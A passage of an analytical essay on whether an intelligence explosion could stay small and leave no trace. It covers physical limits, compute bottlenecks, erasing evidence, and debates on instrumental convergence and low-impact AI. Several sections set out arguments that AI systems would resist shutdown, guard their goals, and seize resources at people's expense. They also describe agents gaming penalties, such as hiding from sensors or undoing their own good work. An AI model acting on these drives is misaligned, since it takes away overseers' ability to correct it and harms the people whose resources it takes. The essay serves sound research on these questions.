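operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, since each one becomes correspondingly slower. If all the mass of one kilogram were available as energy, the limit would be 5.4258 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. That would finish the billion minds' thousand years of work in less than a thousandth of a trillionth of a second.

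Such a machine is not a realistic prospect. A one-litre version would hold about 10<sup>31</sup> bits, but its memory would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. Lloyd calculates that removing its errors would take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off, even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong.

His estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit and took part in about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the kilogram would perform 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. The billion minds need only 10<sup>24</sup>, which a speck lighter than a typical bacterium could supply. Their memory would require much more matter. If each mind needed 10<sup>15</sup> bits, a figure assumed for illustration, a billion of them would fill about 100 grams at one bit per nucleus.

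Getting information in and out would also be a problem, since reading 10<sup>23</sup> bits one after another at 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second would take thousands of years. Lloyd stresses that engineers may never reach his limits, so these figures show only that physics allows an extremely small footprint. The Landauer limit also applies to the largest machines, and Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, works out its implications for a Dyson sphere used as a computer.

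### Could better software carry the explosion alone?

Better software could shrink the footprint without new hardware by reducing the number of operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace continued, the operations needed per mind would fall from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> a second in a little over four years, and the billion minds would need ten gigawatts on today's chips instead of a terawatt.

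Software progress might not continue on fixed hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of the software gains made between 2012 and 2023. Earlier work had estimated the total at about 22,000-fold, but for small models they could account for less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as the amount of computing grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, part of what looks like software progress depended on having ever more chips.

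Software gains could also end in the "fizzle" that Yudkowsky describes, with each gain requiring far more thinking than the last. He argues against this by pointing out that human evolution shows no such pattern, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the previous comparable step. He admits that this is a great oversimplification. It is also weak evidence about software on fixed hardware, because our ancestors' brains were getting larger at the same time.

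According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, capability can grow faster than exponentially even if the time needed to train each successor never gets shorter, so training time need not prevent an explosion.

The main dispute is about experiments. AI researchers find better algorithms by training models and comparing the results, which takes computing power. Millions of AI researchers sharing the existing chips might have plenty of ideas and no way to test them. A standard formula from economics shows how much this matters. Let L be the amount of research labour and C the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. If the two contribute equally, the rate of progress is

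$$R=\left(\tfrac12L^{-s}+\tfrac12C^{-s}\right)^{-1/s},$$

where s measures how badly a shortage of one input holds back the other. With C fixed and unlimited labour, R can rise to at most 2<sup>1/s</sup>. If s is 1, the speed of research can only double. If s is 0.4, it can rise almost sixfold, and if s is 0.1, about a thousandfold. When s is zero or negative there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how readily labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implied that it could do so readily. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest AI systems, and so for the growing computing power needed for an experiment at that size, computing power became a bottleneck. Data from four companies over eleven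 years are too limited to settle which model is right.

People who expect a software explosion reply that C doesn't stay fixed, because better algorithms let experiments need less compute, and that clever researchers could learn more from small tests. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave about a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, software alone would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. The reply about experiments is good for ideas that work at every model size but weaker for improvements that show up only in very large models, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that these have been the important ones. A burst of software progress on existing chips seems quite possible, but how far it would go is much less clear.

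### What thinking cannot replace

Software experiments take place inside computers, but many other subjects require experiments on the physical world. A machine can predict how an alloy will age or how a drug will affect the body, but where the theory is incomplete or the calculation too large, someone has to make the alloy or give the drug and wait. With more thought, a machine can choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but it can't make cells divide faster. Even in Yudkowsky's fast scenario, the AI has to wait 72 hours for the quickest laboratories to deliver its custom proteins. Such experiments need not use much matter, so they would slow a lean explosion more than they would enlarge it.

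The need for more efficient hardware is a bigger obstacle to keeping an intelligence explosion small. Hutter repeats the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff's argument that computing speeds would rise without limit once machines did the research. If speeds double every two years of research, machines that think as fast as people take two years to achieve the next doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But this calculation includes only thinking time. Hutter says that machines in factories would have to make the new computers. Builders can't put up a factory twice as fast just because its designers think twice as fast.

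The energy savings in the table are therefore available only to someone who can manufacture the machines. Chips a thousand times as efficient as those in the last row would run the billion minds on one gigawatt, the output of a single large power station. They would still use 350 times the Landauer minimum at 1,000 bits per operation, so physics clearly allows them. But someone would first have to work out how to make the chips, and build and supply the factories, using the less efficient computers that already exist.

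## Could the machinery be taken apart afterwards without leaving evidence?

Once the machines have finished their work, someone could scrap the chips, the factories that made them and the power stations that ran them. Whether this leaves "no trace" depends on what the phrase means. Strictly, it means that the world ends up exactly as it would have been without the explosion, including every atom and ray of light. More loosely, it could mean that a trace exists but is too faint for anyone to find, or that it is easy to find but mistaken for something natural.

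Better instruments can reveal a faint trace, but they may not help identify one that looks natural. *Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2021) treats detection as a choice between a natural and an artificial origin. If both origins would produce the same observations, no amount of data can distinguish them.

### Heat that has already left

Taking the machinery apart could not erase every trace of it, because its waste heat escapes as infrared light, which nothing can overtake. A thousand years after the machines switch off, the last of that light is a thousand light-years away, and anyone in its path could in principle still detect it.

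Builders can't recall this heat, but they can release less of it. A reversible computer can return to its starting state and needs to release heat only for input, output and correcting errors, so the thinking is the easiest part of an intelligence explosion to undo. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that erasing bits doesn't have to use energy. Instead of releasing heat, it could scramble the spins of a supply of atoms whose spins all point the same way. The used-up supply would look like ordinary matter. However, lining up the spins takes work, unless nature provides such a supply.

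The heat also carries information. Under the laws of motion, two different states of the world never turn into the same state. So if two computers do different calculations and then erase their memories, the light and air around them must still differ in some detail. In principle, someone who knew the exact state of everything afterwards could work backwards to what the computers had calculated.

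In practice, nobody could reconstruct the calculation from its waste heat. A terawatt of heat at room temperature leaves as roughly 10<sup>32</sup> infrared photons a second, and the record of the calculation is spread across all of those photons and every air molecule they have disturbed. A telescope that catches a few of the photons can show how hot the machines were and how much power they used, but not what they computed. So it is much easier to lose what an intelligence explosion computed than to lose the evidence that something happened.

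Even the machinery's heat may be faint evidence. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun and radiates it back into space as heat, so one extra terawatt would be very hard to notice from another star.

### Putting the matter back

Some physical changes are fairly easy to reverse. A factory that has separated the two main isotopes of uranium can blend them again, and purified metals can go back into crushed rock. But the digging, transport and mixing all use energy, which ends up as more heat. Other changes are much harder to undo. Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about 80 terajoules. Turning the fragments back into uranium would take at least that much energy, and nobody has a method for doing it.

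Restoring orbits also takes a lot of energy. Returning an asteroid from the Earth's distance from the Sun to the middle of the asteroid belt takes at least 280 megajoules per kilogram, about six times the energy in a kilogram of petrol.

Rebuilding a planet is harder still. If machines had taken Mercury apart, dropping the pieces back together would release the energy used to lift them, about 5.5 megajoules per kilogram, which is enough to melt the planet. Even if the surface stayed at 1,000 kelvin, that heat would take more than 13,000 years to escape. The rebuilt Mercury would have the right mass but none of its old craters. Melting would also release the gases that geologists use to date rocks, so the surface would appear far too young unless the builders faked those gases too.

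Dumping the material in the Sun would avoid the rebuilding, but the fall of Mercury's whole mass would release as much energy as the Sun gives off in five years. If that heat escaped evenly over a thousand years, the Sun would be half a percent brighter, several times its normal variation over an 11-year cycle, so the disposal might be noticeable while it was going on. Once the material had mixed into the Sun's outer layers, it would raise their iron content by less than half a percent. Astronomers know that content only to within about 10%, so the chemical trace would be too faint to find. The planet would still be missing, but a system without a Mercury doesn't look artificial.

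These problems grow with the amount of matter moved. The table shows what a clean-up would leave behind if it missed one part in a million.

| Machinery | Mass | What the clean-up misses |
|---|---|---|
| A billion AI chips with their servers | 15 million tonnes | 15 tonnes, about a truckload |
| Robots running on 5% of the Earth's sunlight | 10<sup>13</sup> tonnes | 10 million tonnes, more than the Great Pyramid |
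| A thin-film swarm around the Sun | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> tonnes | An asteroid about 6 kilometres across |
| All of Mercury | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> tonnes | An asteroid about 60 kilometres across |

The energy needed to take a body apart can grow faster than its mass. At the same density, a body ten times as massive takes about 46 times as much energy. A larger clean-up also needs more machines, which then have to be removed too.

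### What happens to abandoned machinery

The builders of a Dyson swarm might not have to dismantle it at all. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated what happens when nobody steers the collectors any longer. The average time before a collector hits another is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{t_{\rm orb}}{F}\times\frac{r}{R},$$

where t<sub>orb</sub> is the time one orbit takes, F is the share of the sky around the star that the swarm covers, R is the swarm's distance from the star and r is its thickness. For a thick swarm that covers the whole sky, this is about one orbit. If the orbits are completely scrambled, a full swarm at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star destroys itself within a year or so.

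The destruction accelerates. Collectors on crossing orbits collide at around 30 kilometres a second, about a hundred times the speed needed to shatter something as strong as a satellite. The first fragments are too small to break a whole collector, but they blast out larger pieces that can. Further collisions grind these down until mostly dust is left. For a short time the dust can obscure the star and glow in the infrared. Light from a star like the Sun then pushes the smallest grains out of the system in about one orbit. Around a dim red dwarf, the light is too weak to do this, so the grains grind one another down to a thin gas.

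A carefully arranged swarm would last longer, because its screens could not collide until their orbits had drifted enough to cross. Lacki expects the gravity of planets or companion stars to cause that drift within some millions of years in many systems. Even with scrambled orbits, a sparse swarm of a few hundred planet-sized screens around a Sun-like star could last about 40,000 years. At first each screen would collide only about once in a million years, but fragments from the earliest collisions would destroy the rest much sooner. For simplicity, his model gives all the material the same strength, but he finds that even the strongest material chemistry allows would not survive such collisions near the Sun.

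*Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) asks whether a civilization could have filled the Milky Way a billion years ago and then "vanished without a trace". It suggests that dust from broken swarms would drift between the stars, and that a few grains might land on the Moon gently enough to stay recognisable for billions of years. Those grains would strictly be a trace, but finding them would mean picking a few microscopic particles out of the lunar soil.

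### What would survive on Earth

*The Silurian Hypothesis* (Schmidt and Frank, 2018), the nearest thing to a worked example, asks whether geologists could detect an industrial civilization that had existed on Earth between about 400 million and 4 million years ago. Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that there was one. Their hypothetical civilization makes no effort to hide, so the study shows how much evidence the Earth would erase by itself.

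Buildings and machines would mostly disappear. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and very little ancient land is still exposed. The ocean floor sinks back into the Earth, so no ocean sediment survives from before about 170 million years ago. A species that existed for as short a time as ours has might also leave no fossils. Schmidt and Frank conclude that the chance of finding objects or fossils from a civilization more than about 4 million years old is small.

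Its chemical traces would last longer. In ocean sediment, our own industrial age will probably appear as a layer only a few centimetres thick. Burning fossil fuels has changed the ratio of carbon isotopes, fertilisers have changed the nitrogen, and mining has added metals. Buried plastics may also last a very long time, though nobody knows how long. Factory-made versions of biological molecules could stand out too, because living things almost always make just one of two mirror-image forms, while most industrial methods make both.

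Nuclear war would leave a clearer sign in plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 80.8 million years. About 60% of it would remain after 56 million years, and its only known natural source is exploding stars. But unusual isotope ratios can also occur naturally. Uranium ore in Gabon has less uranium-235 than normal because natural nuclear reactions occurred there about two billion years ago.

Most of the other changes would be ambiguous. About 56 million years ago, during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a large amount of carbon entered the air and oceans, perhaps in less than 5,000 years. The world warmed by 5 to 7°C, the carbon isotopes shifted, and several metals became more abundant. Almost all the changes found so far go in the same direction as those expected from our industrial age and are of similar size. Volcanic activity may explain them. The changes we are causing appear to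 be much faster, but burrowing animals and uneven sediment blur the record, so geologists might not be able to tell a few centuries from a few thousand years.

Schmidt and Frank note that plastics would be distinctive evidence of an earlier civilization, but that such a civilization might never have made them. It would more likely have burned fossil fuels, but natural processes can leave the same carbon signal. Schmidt and Frank warn against assuming an ancient civilization just because nobody has a better explanation, since an imagined civilization could be made to fit almost any observation.

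Wright (2017), in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, is more optimistic about detection. He thinks geologists would probably have noticed an earlier species that affected the Earth as much as we have, at least within the past few hundred million years. Schmidt and Frank's comparison gives a reason to doubt this, because geologists might notice the layer but attribute it to natural causes. Wright agrees that the evidence fades with age. Weather destroys most exposed rock and metal within centuries or millennia, though the largest structures, such as the Great Pyramids, might last tens of thousands of years. Missing ore could remain obvious for perhaps millions of years. Unnatural isotope ratios can last almost indefinitely, but over hundreds of millions or billions of years the movement of the Earth's crust buries nearly everything.

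After a lean explosion on Earth, the industrial society that built the machines would probably leave more evidence than the machines themselves. Recycling every AI chip would still leave the plastics, metals and fallout of the previous century on the sea floor. Removing those would mean dredging sediment across much of the planet.

If the builders had also worked in space, their traces could last much longer. Wright expects the most likely places to find them to be below the surfaces of Mars, the Moon and asteroids, or in the outer Solar System. Small meteorites slowly destroy objects on the Moon's surface, but buried objects might survive and still look artificial long after they stopped working.

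### Would anyone be looking at the right time?

Suppose that one intelligence explosion happens in the Galaxy every million years, on average, and each gives off detectable heat for ten years. *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* (2018) gives the average number of signals crossing the Earth at any moment as

$$N = \frac{L}{\tau} = \frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-5},$$

where L is how long each signal lasts and τ is the average time between events. The chance of seeing one now is therefore about 1 in 100,000, even with perfect telescopes pointed everywhere in the Galaxy. Distance doesn't change this. Light from a distant event takes longer to arrive, but signals still reach the Earth at the same average rate as the events occur. Sixty years of perfect watching would raise the chance to only about 7 in 100,000.

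The chance would be roughly one in ten that light from some intelligence explosion was still crossing the Galaxy. Grimaldi (2020) found in *Demography of galactic technosignatures* that for signals lasting less than about 100,000 years, the number in transit depends only on how often they start. But a ten-year signal forms a shell only ten light-years thick, and the Earth would almost certainly be outside it.

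The lifetime of a trace may differ greatly from that of its makers. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) defines L as the average lifetime of any technosignature, because it is hard to say how long a civilization spread over many stars has lasted when some colonies die out and others change beyond recognition. It also notes that a trace could survive long after its makers were extinct. Nobody knows how often intelligence explosions happen, but suppose one occurs every million years within astronomers' view. If each one's machinery glowed for a million years, astronomers could expect to have one in view at any time. If the machinery were removed after ten years, the expected number in view would be 100,000 times smaller. If each explosion permanently destroyed a planet, ten billion years would leave about 10,000 systems with a planet missing. These systems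 would be far more common than glowing machinery, but they would look natural.

A short event could be the easiest to find if it were bright enough. A galaxy like ours has only about two supernovae a century, but astronomers find thousands a year because they can see them in so many other galaxies. At the rate assumed here, 100,000 similar galaxies would have one intelligence explosion in view at any time, on average. Kipping (2025) argues in *The Eschatian Hypothesis* that the first civilization anyone detects may be in an unusually bright and short-lived phase. In his simple model, if civilizations spent ten years in every million in a bright phase, most detections would be of civilizations in that phase only if it made them more than 2,000 times as bright as usual. This result compares bright civilizations with quiet ones and doesn't give the probability of finding either. An explosion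 that captured a star's light might be bright enough to see in other galaxies, but one that added a terawatt to a planet's heat would not be.

### What would have to remain?

Builders who valued the thinking for its own sake, perhaps as a pleasant experience for the machines, could remove everything when it ended. Most other purposes require leaving something behind.

If the builders wanted to keep an answer, they would have to store it. The record could be very small, but it would slowly decay. Sandberg and colleagues explain that heat can flip a stored bit, and that making the record colder or its parts heavier reduces the risk. Even so, a record that had to last indefinitely would eventually need repairs, which use energy. A cold archive buried in an asteroid would be extremely hard to find. Ivliev expects that an expansion that reached the Solar System long ago would have left small,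 inactive objects of this kind, and he suggests searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits.

If the builders used the answer, its effects would also be evidence. A cure for a disease would change how long people lived, and a design for a better power station would change what they built. People could notice these changes without finding the original computers, though they might credit them to ordinary research.

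The builders might also leave a guard to stop anyone else from starting an intelligence explosion or taking resources they wanted to keep. Vidal and colleagues report estimates that 5 to 300 tonnes of matter fall to Earth from space each day, so a guard the size of a stone could arrive unnoticed. Staying hidden would be harder once it had to act. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilization could protect its territory most simply by preventing any new civilization from arising there, but our existence rules that out here. A civilization that let newcomers arise would eventually have to limit their technology or bring them into its own system, and they might well notice either one.

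## Does every goal give a superintelligence a reason to take more matter?

A superintelligence that could take planets apart, or clear up after itself, would do either only if its goals gave it a reason. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. If this holds for matter, a machine built to prove one theorem would have much the same reason to expand as one built to fill the galaxy with factories, and intelligence explosions that use little matter would be rare.

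### From a chess robot to the stars

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, explains the argument using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

1. The robot has a goal and takes the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
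2. If it can redesign itself, it will remove inconsistencies that waste its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up better off. A machine with no such flaws maximises expected utility, which means that it gives every outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability and picks the action with the highest total.
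3. A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess, so it will resist being switched off. It will also protect its goal, since a robot with a different goal would play less chess.
4. For almost any goal, more space, time, matter and usable energy let a machine do more. The robot will therefore acquire them, and it has no reason of its own to care whom it hurts in the process.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) begins with a separate claim, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting grains of sand. Bostrom then lists five things that would help with most goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He is less sure than Omohundro that a machine would fix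 its inconsistencies, because it may not find them worth fixing if it expects nobody to exploit them.

Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion depends on expansion taking few resources to start. Once self-replicating probes exist, a single successful launch could eventually bring in a large part of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit would justify the effort. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to calculate how best to run and defend it. He makes exceptions for machines that lack the technology to expand this easily and for latecomers who find that rivals have already taken everything. He also admits that nobody fully understands how uncertainty about powerful rivals would change the argument. The argument is therefore strongest for a lone superintelligence that faces no serious opposition.

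A behaviour can be convergent without serving every goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* calls a kind of behaviour convergent if it looks like the best policy for at least 90% of the goals under consideration, a threshold it describes as arbitrary. A goal of using as little matter as possible is an obvious exception to taking more matter. But the percentage of all conceivable goals that favour a behaviour reveals little about the goals people will actually give to machines.

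### A toy universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. Their universe consists of n separate regions. At each time step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Some actions require particular resources, and an action can use resources up or produce more. The agent picks the plan that maximises

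$$U = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n),$$

where s<sub>i</sub> is the final state of region i and U<sub>i</sub> is the value the agent puts on that state.

Suppose humans live in region h and the agent doesn't care what happens there, so U<sub>h</sub> is constant. If the agent can extract resources from h using only resources that its best plan leaves spare, and gets back at least as much as it uses, then at least one of its best plans includes doing so. An equally good plan may leave h alone. But if the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere, every best plan includes taking them.

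An agent that cares a little about region h may still take its resources. Suppose the difference in value between the best and worst things that could happen in h, Δu, is 5, and the agent can achieve 100 in the other regions without resources from h. If it can achieve 108 with them, the gain of 8 is more than it could lose in h, so every best plan takes them. If it can achieve only 103, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will take them. The agent will leave h alone only if taking the resources uses up more than it yields, if it has no use for them elsewhere, or if it values the region as it is by enough to outweigh the gain.

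The paper's example, the Bit Universe, has regions made of bits. The agent can burn any bit to get one unit of energy, permanently ruining it, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible. Suppose region A contains 0000, region h contains 0110, and the agent cares only about A. Without touching h, it can burn two bits of A to turn the other two into 1s. By burning all of h, it can turn A into 1111. If it valued each 1 in h at 0.8 of a 1 in A, it would keep the two 1s in h but burn the two 0s, so people who wanted h to stay exactly as it was would still lose.

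Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that richer supplies elsewhere don't make the Earth worthless. They are replying to some critics who had argued that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so plentiful. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so a machine whose goal always favoured having more would take this too, unless collecting it used more resources than it yielded.

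That reply works less well for a machine that has finished its task and has no further use for resources. In the toy universe, such a machine would have no reason to expand and no reason not to. But its actions there have guaranteed results, whereas a real machine could never be completely sure that it had finished.

### Three goals in numbers

Suppose first that a machine values every tonne of matter equally and already has 100 tonnes. It can use 10 tonnes on a mission with a 50% chance of bringing back 50. The expected gain is 15 tonnes, so it sends the mission, as it would at any chance of success above 20%. The calculation is the same after it has taken a planet, so it still has a reason to take more.

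However, this goal doesn't guarantee a large footprint. The same machine would stake everything it owned on a 51% chance of doubling it. After ten such bets, its expected holdings would be 22% larger, but it would have a 99.9% chance of having nothing left.

Even a goal with a ceiling can give a superintelligence a reason to take more matter, because it can use the matter to check that it has met the goal. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers, first to find a proof and then to check it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion, in which a machine turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for some limited purpose. His 2012 paper describes a machine that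 wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can always use more resources to count and test them again.

Suppose a superintelligence values a correct proof at 1 and anything else at 0. It has found a proof with a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a mistake, and each further check cuts the remaining chance by 90%.

| Check | Chance of a mistake afterwards | Gain from the check | Worth doing if a check costs 0.000001? |
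|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| Second | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009 | Yes |
| Third | 1 in a million | 0.000009 | Yes |
| Fourth | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000009 | No |

If checks carry no penalty, the machine never stops checking. If each check carries a penalty of one-millionth of the proof's value, it stops after three checks. With a penalty a million times smaller, it stops after nine. Any penalty above zero therefore ends the checking, and a small one is enough to keep this machine small.

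The result is less reassuring if certainty improves slowly. Suppose that with M tonnes of machinery the chance of a mistake is 0.001/M, and that each tonne costs the machine c. The best amount to build is

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{0.001}{c}}.$$

At a cost of one-billionth per tonne, the machine would use 1,000 tonnes. At a cost a million times lower, it would use a million tonnes. It would use all of Mercury only if the cost per tonne were below about 10<sup>-44</sup>. So Bostrom's mechanism is sound, but the amount of matter the machine uses depends heavily on his condition that there be no relevant cost.

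A machine might be deterred from taking more matter because its designers subtract from its score for each tonne it uses, or because expanding is dangerous. If there is a one-in-a-million doubt that it has produced the proof it was built to find, further building can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. A 1-in-100,000 chance that people respond by destroying the proof is then enough to deter it. But danger can also favour expansion if the machine's goal is for the proof to exist forever. It then has a reason to build defences, and might treat the same people as a threat to remove.

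Designers could instead tell the machine to accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, an approach economists call satisficing. This removes the reason to keep checking, but a plan that uses a whole planet could still qualify. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a machine could satisfy such a rule by building another powerful agent to do the job. If the goal has a deadline, so that only a proof delivered by Friday counts, the machine has no reason to act after Friday, but it may seize everything useful before then.

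Under the third goal, the machine discounts the future. Suppose it values a tonne 1% less for every year it has to wait. A probe moving at 1% of the speed of light takes about 500 years to reach a nearby star, so it must yield at least 152 times the matter used to send it. At a discount of 5% a year, it must yield 137 billion times as much. Even then, a 10-kilogram self-replicating probe would meet the requirement by converting an asteroid about a kilometre across, if the probe's own mass were the only matter used.

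A machine that discounts the future would not lose its reason to expand as its frontier moved outward. Bostrom notes that discounting reduces the present value of both the resources a future launch uses and the return it brings, so if one hop between stars is worthwhile, the next is too. But discounting limits the length of a single hop. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. At a discount rate of 1% a year, even a probe traveling at nearly the speed of light would have to return about 10<sup>10,900</sup> times the resources spent on it, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A machine with this mild discount rate might therefore fill this galaxy and never leave it.

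### Having more and trying to get it

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. A superintelligence that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. He also rejects the reply that a superintelligence could gather resources at little cost. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the cost low already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

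He then asks what a machine would choose if its desires were random. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each over the other. He still finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, that preserve the machine's present desires, or that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources.

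This is a serious objection to predicting behaviour from intelligence alone, but random desires are a poor model of an engineer's choices. A machine with random desires about whole histories of the world might as easily dislike mining asteroids for its own sake as like it. A machine with a goal such as finding a proof usually has no preference about the means, so mining matters only as a way to get the proof. The bias Gallow describes towards having more choices later may also support part of what he rejects, because matter often provides such choices. He accepts that this bias can overlap with what he rejects in particular decisions, but denies that they are the same.

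*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Gallow and Bostrom. It finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, and some support for the same claim about resources, though only under considerable idealisation. We often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants. The claim about power predicts behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which a lone superintelligence with self-copying factories might well have.

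Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it to some degree, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, a machine might want the matter for another data centre without being willing to take a planet apart.

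He also disputes a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that most reward functions, in a certain sense, favour keeping options open. In a simplified case, a machine can shut down or enter a room where it can choose between two other end states. If the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the three end states at random, shutdown is best in only a third of cases. Turner and colleagues conjecture from results like this that such machines would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

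Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. With 100 such states and two outside, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 98% of cases. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, designers could therefore make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible machine would instead treat all the sheep-counting as one option, counting states is a poor way to predict whether it would avoid shutdown. This is a strong objection to relying on the theorem alone, but it doesn't affect the simpler argument that a machine with an unlimited goal can do more with more matter.

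The Benson-Tilsen and Soares model has a different problem. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, groups it with results on how an agent trades one value against another. In the model, an agent indifferent to people would use their resources, but designers might not build an indifferent agent. Thorstad adds that many such models describe machines intelligent enough to take over the world but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

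In support, Thorstad says he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about what such a system would do, because it shows that the model can recognise an outrageous plan when someone describes it, but not which plans it would choose during a long task when nobody asks about them. Thorstad himself mentions an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes and put a bucket over its head. He thinks more capable systems trained on broader data would make such mistakes less often.

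Even if he is right, a well-behaved machine could still use a great deal of matter. The critics mostly dispute whether a superintelligence would harm people. Moral understanding is a good reason not to strip an inhabited planet, but a much weaker reason to spare Mercury, where nobody lives. An entirely benevolent machine that wanted to create as many happy lives as possible could turn every dead planet it found into living space.

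### Machines that change little and stop

Designers who wanted a lean explosion could make change itself costly. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein propose that a machine should maximise

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where u is its success at the task, R measures how different the world is from how it would have been if nobody had switched the machine on, and μ sets the size of the penalty.

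Suppose a modest plan scores 0.9 on the task and changes the world by 100 units, while a sprawling plan scores 1 and changes it by a million units. If μ is 0.00001, the modest plan totals 0.899 and the sprawling one totals −9. The machine chooses the modest plan for any μ between about 0.0000001 and 0.009. With a larger μ, it does nothing.

That is a comfortable range, but only if R is accurate. If R leaves out almost all the effects of the sprawling plan and gives it an impact of 10, that plan scores higher whatever μ is. R can't count every difference, because even a machine that does nothing except warm the air will eventually change the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest comparing large-scale quantities, such as the air pressure in a city or closing prices on a stock exchange. A clever machine might have effects that such a list doesn't cover.

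A penalty of this kind could give a machine a reason to dismantle its equipment. Suppose that removing the modest plan's machinery would reduce the plan's impact from 100 units to 1. The total would rise from 0.899 to 0.89999, so the machine would remove the machinery if the work itself took less than 0.00099 off the total. But if R counts only the final state of the world, the machine could also follow the sprawling plan and clean up afterwards. A clean-up that missed one part in a million would leave one unit of change, for a total of 0.99999. The machine would therefore choose the sprawling plan, despite its huge temporary footprint. To keep the explosion small throughout, the penalty must also count temporary changes. It must cover space as well as the Earth, and extend far enough ahead that the machine gains nothing by delaying its expansion.

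A strict penalty on changing the world would also discourage the machine from making useful changes, such as providing a cure for cancer, which would alter millions of lives. Armstrong and Levinstein consider a case in which an asteroid is heading for the Earth and people need two coordinates to aim a laser at it. Two machines each work out one coordinate, on the assumption that nobody will read the other's answer. Either answer alone would change very little, but people can use both to save the planet. This method only works if people know in advance how to combine the answers safely, which would be hard for discoveries they don't yet understand.

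Penalizing a machine for making the world differ from how it would have been without the machine can also make it undo its own good work. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. Once the robot has the reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back and letting it break. Similarly, a machine that had cured a disease might have a reason to let the patients die.

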